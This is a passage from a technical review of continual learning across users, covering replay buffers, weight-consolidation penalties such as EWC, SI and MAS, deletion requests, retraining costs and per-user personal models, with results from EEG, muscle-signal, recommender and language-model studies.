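Compression cannot explain most of these gains. ADaCoRe uses a different network, and its BrainUICL figures are identical to those in the original BrainUICL paper, so the comparison changes both the network and the buffer. The fair comparison is within ADaCoRe's own pipeline, which reached 54.3% on the emotion data without compression and 55.6% with it. This suggests that a team can discard most of the stored signal without losing accuracy.

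Accuracy depends heavily on how the team discards data. Simple linear downsampling cut accuracy on the emotion data to 22.6%. When there was room for only 135 full recordings, selecting them at random gave 16.8%, while choosing typical examples with high-confidence labels gave 54.5%. Restoring a 30-second segment adds only about 3 milliseconds to the 18 that the network takes on one processor thread.

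### Stand-ins for stored data

A team that cannot keep recordings can store a summary of them instead. Li, Shin and Choi (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Non-Exemplar Continual Learning for Cross-subject EEG Decoding*, store one *prototype* for each class, such as imagined movement of the left hand. The prototype is the average of the network's internal features for that class. While the model trains on a new person, one penalty pulls that person's features towards the stored prototypes, and another keeps the new model consistent with the previous one.

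In a test on nine people who imagined one of four movements, naive updating lowered accuracy on earlier users by 42.7 points and ended at 32.3% average accuracy, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Two methods that replay stored data ended between 46 and 50%. The prototype method reached 77.2%, with no average drop in accuracy on earlier users. On a second dataset with two movements, naive updating lowered accuracy on earlier users by 22.2 points, while the prototype method again caused no drop.

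These results are striking, but they come from only nine people, and the method needs labels from each of them. A single average also describes a class badly if people produce it in several distinct ways. The stored prototypes are an exponential moving average over users, so if the averaging rate is fixed, the influence of the earliest users fades as it would in naively updated weights.

Another option is to replace the old data with artificial recordings, which usually requires a second model to generate them. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) lists the difficulties: the samples may represent the old data poorly, the second model is also prone to forgetting, and producing enough samples takes a lot of computing.

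Language models can do without the second model because they already generate text. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) freeze a copy of the model before each update and sample text from it, giving it only the start-of-text marker. They then train the model on the new data, while penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the frozen copy's on the sampled text. When they taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write code in a hardware language, this almost completely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge.

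When the researchers replayed another model's training data as a substitute, a loss that penalised changes in the model's predictions still reduced forgetting. But ordinary next-word training on the same data made forgetting worse than no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text.

Generated replay also fails when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million parameters mainly on English and then taught them Spanish. A model that had been trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without losing English, but one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Most of their experiments used small models and a single new task.

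Text sampled from the current model cannot restore what the model has already forgotten about the first user. After a long sequence of users, it also contains little about any one of them. If one user's material made up a thousandth of what the model generates, about ten of every 10,000 samples would help preserve it. Self-generated replay is therefore better suited to preserving general abilities than individual preferences.

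### When replay helps less

Replay protects only what the buffer covers. *Replay on Demand* (2026) adjusts the share of replayed data during training according to how far the loss on that data has risen above its starting level. This uses computing only where forgetting shows up, but if a user has no samples in the buffer, the model could get much worse for that user without triggering more replay.

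*Forget Forgetting* (2025) finds that a large replay buffer greatly reduces forgetting but also weakens the learning signal from new data, so the model adapts less. This matches the last column of the table of replay weights.

Even replaying all earlier data may not prevent forgetting. In *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) analyse a small network that trains at every stage on all the data so far. Each sample contains a signal that indicates the right answer and random noise that the network can memorise instead. They prove that accuracy on an early task can fall from nearly perfect to near chance if the noise from later tasks outweighs the signal relevant to the early one. A task that the network failed to learn at first can also become learnable once related tasks add to its signal.

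The proofs cover two-class tasks with few samples and very high-dimensional data, and the experiments use synthetic data. If the result carries over to people, users with weak or unusual signals, for instance from poor electrode contact, are most at risk. The theory also supports putting tasks with strong signals first, so a team with a backlog of users could start with the cleanest recordings.

Mixing old and new data in one batch is the standard method, but a team can also train on the new user first and then revisit earlier users one after another. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, compare the two in linear models with more weights than samples. For two tasks, revisiting separately causes less forgetting exactly when

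(a‖w₁ − w₂‖² + bσ²) / ‖w₁‖² > 1

where w₁ and w₂ are the two tasks' true weights, σ² is the noise in the data, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the sizes of the model, the dataset and the buffer. Mixed replay is therefore better for similar tasks with little noise, and separate replay for dissimilar ones. When tasks conflict, their gradients pull a mixed batch in different directions.

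On image classification, they also tried a hybrid that mixes in most old tasks but revisits the least similar one separately at the end of each update. Over 20 tasks from a standard benchmark, it raised final accuracy from 68.0% to 72.3%. The drop in forgetting can overstate the benefit, though. On one set of five tasks, where the researchers had corrupted one task's images, forgetting fell from 15.2 to 1.9 points, but final accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. By the same estimate as for the muscle decoder, accuracy on a task right after its own update must have dropped by about eight points. The hybrid ends each update on old data, which undoes part of what the model has just learned.

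Mixed replay is the sensible default when all users make the same gestures with the same device. Separate replay ends training on an earlier user's data, so it favours that person over the current user, who is probably the one waiting to use the model.

### Privacy and deletion

A replay buffer stores personal data and becomes more useful the longer the team keeps it. Li and colleagues cite both privacy and memory as reasons to avoid storing EEG at all. Compressed signals and intermediate features take less space, but they may not be anonymous, since they preserve much of what distinguishes one person from another. Text sampled from a language model can also repeat private details the model has memorised.

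If a user asks for their data to be deleted, the team can remove their samples from the buffer, provided it stored a user ID with each one. It also has to find any compressed copies and any saved models trained on the samples. Prototypes are harder because each is a running average over many users' data, and the team can subtract one user's contribution only if it kept a separate record of it.

If a user asks for their data to be removed, emptying the buffer stops future replay but does not remove what the model has already learned from that data. To remove that reliably, the team must either restore a checkpoint from before the user's first update and repeat the later updates without their data, or retrain from scratch without it. Both methods require the other users' data, so a team that keeps only a small buffer may be unable to honour the request fully without losing much of what the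 model learned from everyone else.

### Retraining on everything

Full retraining is replay with a buffer that holds all past data, usually starting again from the original weights. It avoids most of the choices above, such as the sampling rule and replay weight, and the order in which data arrived no longer matters. It also tends to give better results. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that replaying raw data often works better than penalizing weight changes, but that even combining the two performs worse than training on all the data.

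Retraining on all the data so far after each of 27 users means processing 1 + 2 + … + 27 = 378 users' worth of data, 14 times as much as naive updating. For 1,000 users, the factor is about 500. With replay, adding 16 stored samples to a batch of 32 increases the computation per step by about 50%, however many users came before.

Retraining less often removes most of this difference. If a team retrains whenever the number of users has doubled, it processes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 users' worth of data by the time it reaches 1,000 users, which is about as much as naive updating processes. Between retrainings, it can add new users by fine-tuning with replay.

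Even frequent retraining is practical for small models. The HGRN decoder needs about 6.7 million operations to process a window, and training takes roughly three times as many. A pass over a million windows takes about 20 trillion operations, which a single graphics card can complete in seconds or minutes. Retraining is the better option for a team with a model of this size and permission to keep the data. The team would still need to run the usual release test, since a retrained model can get worse for some users.

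Replay is the better choice when the model is too large to retrain often, when a new user needs a working model within minutes, or when the team is allowed to keep only a small part of each user's data.

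## Penalising changes that would harm earlier users

A team that cannot keep users' recordings can still store an approximation of how earlier users' losses depend on the model's weights. Regularisation uses this approximation to add a penalty to the current user's loss, which discourages the weight changes that would most increase earlier users' losses.

Suppose training on user 1 ends at the weights θ₁, where user 1's loss L₁ is as low as it can go. The slope there is zero, so close to θ₁ the loss is approximately

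L₁(θ) ≈ L₁(θ₁) + ½ Σ hᵢ (θᵢ − θ₁ᵢ)²

where i runs over the weights and hᵢ is the curvature for weight i. If the team adds the last term to user 2's loss, training minimises an estimate of both users' losses together, much as joint training would, but without any of user 1's data. The team has to store two numbers per weight, hᵢ and θ₁ᵢ. For the HGRN muscle decoder, which has about 339,000 weights, these take up 2.7 megabytes, compared with 20 for the replay buffer.

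The formula treats each weight separately, although the effect of changing one weight usually depends on the others. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* that storing the curvature for every pair of weights would prevent any loss on earlier tasks in linear regression, provided that one set of weights fits all the tasks. For the HGRN, this would require 115 billion numbers, or about 460 gigabytes. The usual methods therefore store one number per weight, even though this introduces some error.

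### Estimating which weights matter

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). For user 2, it minimises

L₂(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₁ᵢ)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and Fᵢ, the *Fisher information*, stands in for the curvature. To compute Fᵢ, the team runs the trained model on user 1's samples, takes the gradient of the log-probability of the label with respect to weight i, squares it and averages over the samples. At a minimum, if the model's probabilities match the data, this average equals the curvature.

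In the exact version of Fᵢ, the labels come from the model's own probabilities. Most teams use the recorded labels instead, which gives the *empirical* Fisher information. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that the penalty then discourages any change, up or down, in the loss on each old sample. A small change Δ in the weights changes that loss by about g·Δ, where g is the sample's gradient. Averaging the square of this over the samples, and ignoring products of changes to different weights, gives the sum in the penalty, Σ FᵢΔᵢ².

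Wiest also finds that it gives little weight to samples the model fits well, because their gradients are tiny, although later training can still make the model forget them. In a two-way classifier, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the right label. Because the gradient is squared, a sample with p = 0.7 counts 900 times as much as one with p = 0.99 for the same input. With the exact Fisher information, which uses p(1 − p), the ratio is about 21. So a user whom the model serves very well may get almost no protection.

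*Synaptic intelligence* (SI), from *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), estimates each weight's importance during training. *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR* (2025) explains that SI keeps a running tally of how much each weight's movements have reduced the loss, adding −g × (change in the weight) at every step. At the end of a user's turn, SI divides the tally by the square of the weight's overall change. In the one-weight model, moving a distance d to the best value lowers the loss by hd²/2, so the result is h/2, or half the curvature.

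While a penalty is active, it contributes to the gradient. *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) compared tallies with and without that contribution and found no noticeable difference.

*Memory aware synapses* (MAS) measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to each weight. It takes the gradient of the squared length of the output vector and averages its absolute value over the inputs. This doesn't depend on whether the outputs are right, so it needs no labels, and a team could compute it from a patient's unlabelled sleep recordings. *Memory Aware Synapses* (2017) reports that the importance values adapt towards the most frequent data. In a product, that would favour heavy users unless the team used the same number of samples from each person.

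| Method | Importance of a weight | When to compute it | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Average squared gradient of the label's log-probability | After each user | Needed in the usual version |
| SI | Fall in loss due to the weight, divided by its squared movement | During training | Needed |
| MAS | Average absolute gradient of the squared output length | After each user | Not needed |

With any of the three, an update runs as follows:

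1. Train on the first user without a penalty.
2. Compute the importance values from that user's data, save them with a copy of the weights, and delete the data.
3. Train on the next user with the penalty, which pulls each weight towards its saved value in proportion to its importance.
4. Add the new user's importance values to the stored ones, replace the saved weights with the current ones, and continue.

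Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the early EWC experiments on scrambled and rotated digits in a paper that reused the title *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They found that EWC forgot significantly less than naive updating but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently. However, the importance values may help less than their complexity suggests. Levinstein and colleagues cite studies in which an equal pull on every weight often worked about as well. That version is worth trying first because it needs no importance values.

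### Two users who want different things

Take the one-weight model again. User 1 is served best when the weight is 0 and user 2 when it is 1, and both losses have a curvature of 1. After user 1's turn the weight is 0. Training on user 2 with the penalty minimises

(θ − 1)²/2 + λθ²/2

and ends at θ = 1/(1 + λ).

| Strength λ | Final weight | User 1's loss | User 2's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
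| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.41 |

When the penalty strength λ is 1, both users have the same loss and their total loss is lowest. When λ is 9, the model barely adapts to user 2. No penalty strength suits both users, because no single value of the model's weight does.

Importance values help when the users depend on different weights. If the curvature is h₁ for user 1 and h₂ for user 2, the final weight is h₂/(h₂ + λh₁). At λ = 1, a weight that matters ten times as much to user 1 as to user 2 moves only an eleventh of the way, while a weight that user 1 doesn't need moves all the way. But two people who make the same gestures with the same armband probably rely on much the same weights, so protecting those weights for one person blocks changes the other needs.

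### Equal weighting looks like freezing

With more than two users, the penalties add up. Suppose that every user has the same curvature h, that the importance values are exact and that λ = 1. When user k arrives, the stored importance is (k − 1)h and the saved weight is θₖ₋₁. The minimum is at

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ + (θₖ* − θₖ₋₁)/k

where θₖ* is user k's best value. This is the 1/k schedule that gives every user the same share of the final weight. By the 27th user, the model moves less than 4% of the way.

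Researchers often criticise these methods because the model becomes rigid after many users. In this setting, the rigidity results directly from counting people equally, and joint training on all users' data would give the 27th user the same small share of influence. The rigidity is a fault only if the newest user should count for more, or if the penalty is stronger than the evidence from earlier users justifies.

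An excessive λ does real damage over a long sequence. The table gives the shares after 27 users.

| Penalty | First user's share | 27th user's share |
|---|---|---|
| None, 100 steps per user | Almost zero | 63% |
| Summed importance, λ = 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Summed importance, λ = 9 | 66% | 0.4% |
| Importance with decay 0.9, λ = 1 | 1.1% | 9.7% |

At λ = 9 the model mostly serves whoever came first, which is the reverse of what naive updating does.

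The last row is *online EWC*, which multiplies the stored importance values by a decay factor γ before adding a new user's. With γ = 0.9 and equal importance from each user, the total levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times one user's importance, and the newest user's share settles at 1/11, or 9%. Decay brings back a mild weighting towards recent users. By the random-walk formula, a 9% share is right when the variance of the drift between consecutive users is about 1% of the variance between people.

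Methods also differ in where the penalty pulls the weights. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) describes EWC as keeping a separate penalty for each task, centred on the weights saved after that task, and SI and MAS as using one penalty centred on the latest weights. Separate penalties count early users twice, because the weights saved after user 2 are already a compromise with user 1. After three users with λ = 1, the users' shares of influence on the weights are 50%, 17% and 33%. A single penalty centred on the latest weights gives each user a third. *Progress & Compress* (2018), which introduced online EWC, used a version very similar to one Huszár had proposed in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017), and added the decay.

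λ is hard to tune on a short trial because the penalty grows as importance accumulates across users. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose a strength on six wearers of the muscle decoder and found that it did not carry over to all 27. If importance simply adds up, the penalty on the 27th wearer is about five times as strong as on the sixth. They settled on λ = 30, the largest value that let the network keep learning throughout the sequence, but EWC still prevented far less forgetting than replay did. A team should tune λ on a sequence as long as the one it expects, and check how well the model learns the last few users.

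The tuned value is also far above 1, the value the derivation suggests. Wiest's flaw is a plausible reason. A network trained for many passes on one person's data fits most of those samples well, so the empirical Fisher information is much smaller than the true curvature.

### A test on emotion recognition

Peire, Li and Schuller ran the most thorough test of these penalties across people in *Affect and Effect*. They used two public sets of EEG recordings from people watching film clips. DREAMER contains recordings from 23 people, made with a cheap 14-channel wireless headset and labelled with four emotion classes. SEED contains three sessions from each of 15 people, recorded with a 62-channel laboratory system and labelled with three classes. They trained EEGNet, a small convolutional network, on about 80% of the people in each set in sequence and held out the rest. They used the online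 version of EWC with a decay of 0.9.

| Dataset and method | Final average accuracy | Backward transfer | F1 on held-out users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMER, naive updating | 29.7% | −0.52 | 0.22 |
| DREAMER, EWC | 34.9% | −0.24 | 0.25 |
| DREAMER, SI | 33.7% | −0.31 | 0.23 |
| DREAMER, MAS | 33.2% | −0.40 | 0.23 |
| SEED, naive updating | 52.4% | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| SEED, EWC | 52.2% | −0.14 | 0.44 |
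| SEED, SI | 50.9% | −0.19 | 0.43 |
| SEED, MAS | 50.1% | −0.21 | 0.42 |

All three penalties significantly reduced forgetting on both datasets, and EWC roughly halved it. Final accuracy rose by only five points on DREAMER, where random guessing would score 25%, and did not rise on SEED.

Most of EWC's apparent gain came from learning less about each user. Adding forgetting back to final accuracy, as for the muscle decoder, suggests that right after each DREAMER user's turn, naive updating was about 80% accurate on that user and EWC a little under 60%. On SEED, the same estimate is about 82% for naive updating and 66% for EWC, a difference that cancels the whole reduction in forgetting.

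No penalty significantly improved forward transfer, the researchers' measure of how well the model does on people it has not yet learned from. But the averages come from only five runs, so a modest improvement could easily be missed. On SEED, for example, forward transfer was 0.171 with EWC and 0.151 without it. The researchers chose the penalty strengths after preliminary runs, with no separate validation set, which if anything favours the penalties.

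They tested four explanations for the weak results.

Noise corrupts the importance values. The average squared gradient is the variance of the gradient plus the square of its mean, so anything that makes gradients more variable makes a weight look more important. At a minimum of the loss, the mean gradient is zero, and if the model fits the data properly, the variance equals the curvature. But muscle artefacts and self-reported emotion labels add extra variance, which distorts the importance values.

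When the researchers made gradients noisier by using smaller batches, SI's importance estimates increased with the noise (correlations of 0.94 on DREAMER and 0.91 on SEED). MAS was less affected, with a correlation of 0.66 between batch size and importance on DREAMER and none on SEED. The empirical Fisher information needed about 500 samples to come close to the exact Fisher information. Yet MAS, the method least sensitive to this noise, reduced forgetting the least, so noisy estimates are probably not the main problem.

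Conflict between users is a more likely explanation. The researchers compared the gradients of consecutive users on the weights that ranked among the most important for both. These gradients often pointed in opposing directions, and EWC did not remove the conflict. As in the two-user example, but across thousands of weights, the penalty can only produce a compromise between the values that are best for each user.

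The stored importance also kept growing, and the weights moved less with each new person. The growth was roughly linear for SI and MAS, but less steady for EWC because of its decay. The researchers conclude that the methods cannot scale to long sequences. But if everyone is to count equally, the weights should move less with each new person, so the smaller movements alone don't show that the penalty was too strong. A comparison with joint training would help settle this, but the study doesn't report one.

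The results also depended on the order in which the model was trained on users. Over five orders, EWC's F1 score ranged from 0.157 to 0.275 for one held-out person in DREAMER and from 0.324 to 0.590 for one in SEED. For the same two people, naive updating varied about as much on DREAMER and somewhat less on SEED, where it ranged from 0.395 to 0.586. The researchers also plotted results for other held-out people and concluded that the penalties cannot guarantee consistent performance across orders. Exact penalties would make the order irrelevant, since every user would have the same share. The wide spread suggests that the importance values were far from exact, though some of the spread is probably noise because each range comes from one person's data.

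The researchers' broader objection is that these methods are designed for the wrong goal. They wanted a model that works for new users, whereas the penalties preserve accuracy for earlier ones, which helps new users only if they resemble the earlier ones. The DREAMER result is more encouraging for a product whose earlier users come back, because the model did end up serving those users better.

### Theory in favour of a rising strength

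Levinstein and colleagues make a theoretical case for penalties that grow. They study linear regression tasks in random order, with an equal pull on every weight:

½‖Xw − y‖² + (λₜ/2)‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²

where X and y are the data of task t and wₜ₋₁ the weights before it. They assume that some set of weights w* solves every task perfectly. With a well-chosen fixed strength, the expected average loss after k tasks is at most

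5D²R² (ln k)/k

where D is the distance from the starting weights to w* and R measures the scale of the data. If the strength rises as

λₜ = (13R²/3) × (k + 1)/(k − t + 2)

the bound becomes 20D²R²/(k + 1). No method can guarantee a faster rate than 1/k in the worst case.

For 27 tasks, this schedule makes the last penalty 14 times as strong as the first. Most of the increase comes late, and the strength has not yet doubled by the halfway point. Reducing the number of training steps by the same amount with each task gives the same guarantee without any penalty.

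Both recipes require the team to know k in advance, but a team whose product keeps signing up users doesn't know it. Their advantage over naive updating has also shrunk since 2025. Levinstein and colleagues left open whether a rate of 1/k requires a penalty, and Dereziński and Dong have since proved that it does not.

Assuming a common solution rules out the conflicts that Peire, Li and Schuller observed. When users' best values differ, the reason to strengthen the penalty over time is simply that the current weights reflect increasingly many people. Similarly, Karpel and Soudry found that the best fixed learning rate shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

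### Penalising changes in the answers

A penalty can also apply to what a model predicts and leave the weights free to move. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned language models by minimising

L(θ) + β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output probabilities on the training prompts and β is the strength. For small weight changes, this divergence is approximately a quadratic penalty that uses the *full* Fisher information, including the pairs of weights that EWC leaves out. The team never has to compute or store that matrix. With low-rank adapters it doesn't need a second copy of the model either, because switching the adapter off recovers the original.

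They combined the penalty with *approximate replay*, mixing in passages from a public collection of web text because the original training data of most open models is secret. They tested four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Each learned one of five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline, from only 1,000 examples. They measured forgetting as the average drop on six tests of general ability, and plasticity as the gain in similarity to the reference answers. This similarity started at about 81 out of 100.

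| Web passages per training example | β | Forgetting (points) | Gain on the new task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The last combination reduced forgetting more than sevenfold without hurting performance on the new task, but it quadruples the amount of training data to process. Replaying one passage per example achieves most of the benefit with half as much data. A team that can accept a smaller gain on the new task can nearly eliminate forgetting by using β = 0.01 without replay.

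Without either remedy, larger models forgot more. The 14-billion-weight model lost 20.9 points and ended up scoring slightly lower than the untouched 1.5-billion-weight model, even though its adapter was 0.28% of the model's size.

This experiment measured the loss of general ability after one task, not what earlier users lose. With a sequence of users, the choice of reference model matters. If the reference stays the original model, the penalty pulls answers back towards what they were before user 1's update, which works against keeping user 1's preferences. Using the latest model as the reference avoids this, but the penalty then protects that model's answers only on the current user's prompts. To protect earlier users more fully, the team needs prompts like theirs, either saved in a buffer or generated by the model. Riemer and colleagues tried model-generated text but could not make it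 varied enough to help much, whereas Marek and colleagues had considerable success with it.

### Recommenders that choose what to keep

A uniform penalty suits recommenders badly because some people's tastes change much faster than others'. Yoo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Plasticity*, set the balance separately for each user. Their method, PISA, groups items into clusters and measures how far each user's position relative to the clusters has shifted since the last update. It turns the shift into a plasticity weight

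σ(shift − average shift)

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The stability weight is 1 minus this. For people with stable tastes, a penalty keeps their *embedding* (the list of numbers that represents them in the model) close to the previous one. For people whose tastes are changing fast, a similar term pulls the embedding towards a copy of the model fine-tuned on the new data alone. A setting controls whether this applies to everyone or only to the most stable and most changeable users.

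In tests on purchases of CDs and video games and on visits to places, the researchers reported that PISA or its plasticity-only variant outperformed the best competing method by an average of 6.8%. The average is closer to 6% if the comparison always uses the best competing method in their results, including plain fine-tuning. On video games, the version that only penalised change did worse than plain fine-tuning, which has no penalty. Plain fine-tuning also outperformed full retraining on all three datasets. When the researchers shuffled the purchases so that time no longer mattered, full retraining did better, which suggests that the old data had become less useful because tastes and products had changed.

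Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SA-CAISR*, try to remove outdated knowledge from the old model before using it as a guide. They compute the old model's Fisher information on the *new* data. A high value means that the new data produces large gradients for a weight, which they take as a sign that the weight holds outdated knowledge. In each batch, they randomly set some of these weights to zero in a frozen copy of the old model, then train the new model to represent each user's history similarly to this copy.

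Across four datasets, this raised recall (how often the item a user chose next was among the top 20 recommendations) by an average of 2.0% over ADER, a replay method, with 97.5% less memory and 47% less training time. EWC had lower recall than plain fine-tuning on two of the four datasets (38.1% against 39.4% for one online shop, and 20.8% against 21.9% for sports goods). Much of the improvement came from the filtering, without which recall for the online shop fell from 48.0% to 44.0%.

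EWC protects weights that have large squared gradients on old data, while SA-CAISR discards weights that have large squared gradients on new data. A weight that matters to all users could score highly on both, so SA-CAISR's filter may also remove knowledge that is still useful. The tests might not reveal this, because Song and colleagues, like Yoo and colleagues, scored each model only on the period after its update. Neither study tested whether the model still predicted the choices of people who had since stopped visiting.

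## Keeping a population model and adding a personal part

With replay and penalties, a team still trains one set of weights for everybody, so two users who need different things get a compromise. A team that can tell its users apart can instead freeze a population model and train a separate personal part for each user, as in One PEFT Per User. When a user returns, the team loads the population model with that user's part. Anyone without a part gets the population model alone. New users then affect existing ones only when the team retrains the population model, and the team then has to rebuild the personal parts to fit it.

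### How much to trust one person's data

A new user supplies few samples, so a personal part fitted to those samples alone would mostly fit noise. Suppose, as in the one-weight model, that each user has one best value. These values vary around a population mean μ with variance τ², and each sample from a user equals their best value plus noise of variance σ². After n samples with average x̄, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is

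w x̄ + (1 − w) μ, where w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls each person's estimate towards the mean. With σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, it works out as follows:

| Samples from the user | Weight on their own data | Error using only the population mean | Error using only their own data | Error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
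| 36 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

With one sample, the user is better off with the population model than with a model of their own. By 36 samples, the population model contributes little.

Training with a penalty gives the same estimate. Minimising

½ Σ (xᵢ − θ)² + (λ/2)(θ − μ)²

over the user's samples puts a weight of n/(n + λ) on their own data, so the right strength is λ = σ²/τ², which is 4 here. This is the same kind of penalty that regularisation uses to protect earlier users, but here it protects the new user from their own noisy data. A team can estimate τ² from how much its training users differ from one another.

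Under this formula, a newcomer also has little effect on everyone else. Suppose 100 people already use the product and a new person's best value is 2 above the mean. If the team freezes μ, nobody else's estimate changes. If it adds the newcomer to the average, μ rises by about 0.02. The estimate for an existing user with 4 samples then moves by 0.01, and for one with 36 samples by 0.002. Under naive updating with 100 steps per user, the shared weight would move 63% of the way to the newcomer's best value, a change of 1.26 for everyone.

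### A decoder trained on thousands of people

In *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, Kaifosh and Reardon (2025) at Meta tested this design with a wristband that records muscle signals. They first trained a separate gesture decoder on data from each of 100 people. For 98% of them, their own decoder worked better than any of the others. They found no obvious clusters of similar people, so a few models for different types of wearer would probably not have been enough.

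They then trained generic decoders on pooled data from many people. For handwriting, in which the wearer writes with their fingers held as if around a pen, they used data from up to 6,527 people. Twenty new people wrote with the generic decoder at a median of 20.9 words per minute without calibration.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the generic handwriting decoder for each of 40 held-out people. When the generic model had been trained on 6,400 people, fine-tuning on 20 minutes of a person's own data reduced the median error rate by 16%. In a person-by-person comparison using the largest model, personalisation helped 88% of people, and the median improvement was about 8%.

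They also tested each personalised copy on the other 39 people. The copies did better than the generic model in only 7% of these pairings, and error rose by about 9% on average. If they had instead fine-tuned a single decoder on these people in turn, each update would probably have made it worse for most of the others.

Minute for minute, a person's own data helped far more than other people's. For a generic model trained on 25 people, 14,000 more minutes of writing from others helped as much as 20 minutes of the person's own. For a model trained on 200 people, the same 14,000 minutes helped only as much as about one minute of the person's own.

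Even so, personalisation helped less as the generic model improved. The researchers found that signals in the deeper layers of their gesture decoder depended more on the gesture and less on who was wearing the band, which may explain this. In the shrinkage formula, a better shared network reduces τ², the variation between people that is left for a personal part to capture.

Fine-tuning helped most for people who had poor results with the generic model, but it worsened results for a few who already had good ones. Stopping the fine-tuning early prevented some of these losses, but a team needs extra data from each person to decide when to stop. The team can use the same data to check whether the personal part beats the population model, and discard that part if it doesn't. These results come from recorded signals, so they don't show how much faster people would write.

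### A personal part can forget too

Storing each user's personal part separately stops users from overwriting one another, but training that part on new data can still overwrite what it learned earlier. De Lange, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2023), in *EgoAdapt*, measured this with video from 50 people wearing head-mounted cameras. They trained a population model on other people's video, then adapted a separate copy to each wearer's video in the order it was recorded. The model had to identify the action in each 2.1-second clip as a verb and a noun, and the data contained 2,740 such combinations.

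For the 40 wearers reserved for the final test, each copy was scored on new clips just before it was trained on them, and at the end on all of that wearer's past clips. Accuracy is averaged over actions, so rare actions count as much as common ones.

| Method | New clips | Past clips |
|---|---|---|
| Population model, no adaptation | not reported | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning with replay | 5.9% | 34.2% |
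| Fine-tuning, 10 updates per batch | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Replay, 10 updates per batch | 10.6% | 77.7% |

Replaying a wearer's own earlier clips, chosen to balance the different actions, greatly improved accuracy on past clips with almost no loss of accuracy on new ones. However, the copies had already trained on all the past clips, so much of this improvement may be memorisation. Memorisation would help a wearer who repeats an action in the same kitchen more than one who repeats it somewhere else.

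The accuracy on new clips is also less impressive than it looks, because people tend to continue what they are doing. A model that adapts quickly benefits from this without learning anything lasting about the person. A rule that predicted the most common action in the previous batch scored 7.7%, better than fine-tuning with one update per batch.

De Lange and colleagues tested the adapted copies for 10 other wearers on every one of those wearers' videos. Each copy did better than the population model on its own wearer's video and mostly did worse on the others, as with handwriting. In one exception, a copy also did better than the population model for a second wearer, who shared 23% of the first wearer's actions.

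### What to store for each person

The smallest useful personal part is a set of normalisation statistics. Many networks rescale each internal feature x to (x − m)/s, where m and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. A device can replace m and s with values computed from its own user's data. If one wearer's signals are twice as strong as average, dividing by their own s removes the difference. This requires no labels and no training, but it can't correct for a person who makes a gesture in an unusual way.

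An early paper by De Lange, Leonardis and colleagues, *Unsupervised Model Personalization while Preserving Privacy and Scalability*, combined this method with a server that merges several models for each user. They simulated users by blurring, brightening or otherwise altering photographs. Adapting the statistics on the device gave promising results. How the server merged the models depended more on the models themselves than on the user's data, so the server personalised very little.

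A team can instead retrain only the output layer. In the EgoAdapt experiments on 10 wearers, this raised accuracy on new clips by 5.3 points over the population model, compared with 4.9 for retraining all the weights. On past clips, it raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, compared with 2.6 for retraining all the weights. An output layer can quickly learn which actions a person performs often, but adapting the features as well helped the model retain more of what it learned.

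For language models, the usual personal part is a low-rank adapter. Retraining each user's adapter whenever their history grows takes a lot of computing. In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) avoid per-user training with a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs another network's weights. They train it once, on many users, to produce adapters that help a frozen language model predict what each user will write.

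For each user, WASP stores a state of fixed size, 8.7 megabytes, instead of the full history. When a new batch of the user's texts arrives, the hypernetwork starts from

(1 − Λ) Z₀ + Λ Zₜ₋₁

where Z₀ is a starting state that all users share, Zₜ₋₁ is this user's previous state and Λ is a set of learned weights between them. It then combines the result with the new texts to produce an updated state and a new adapter. The formula resembles shrinkage, except that Λ comes from training on other users and not from counting this user's samples.

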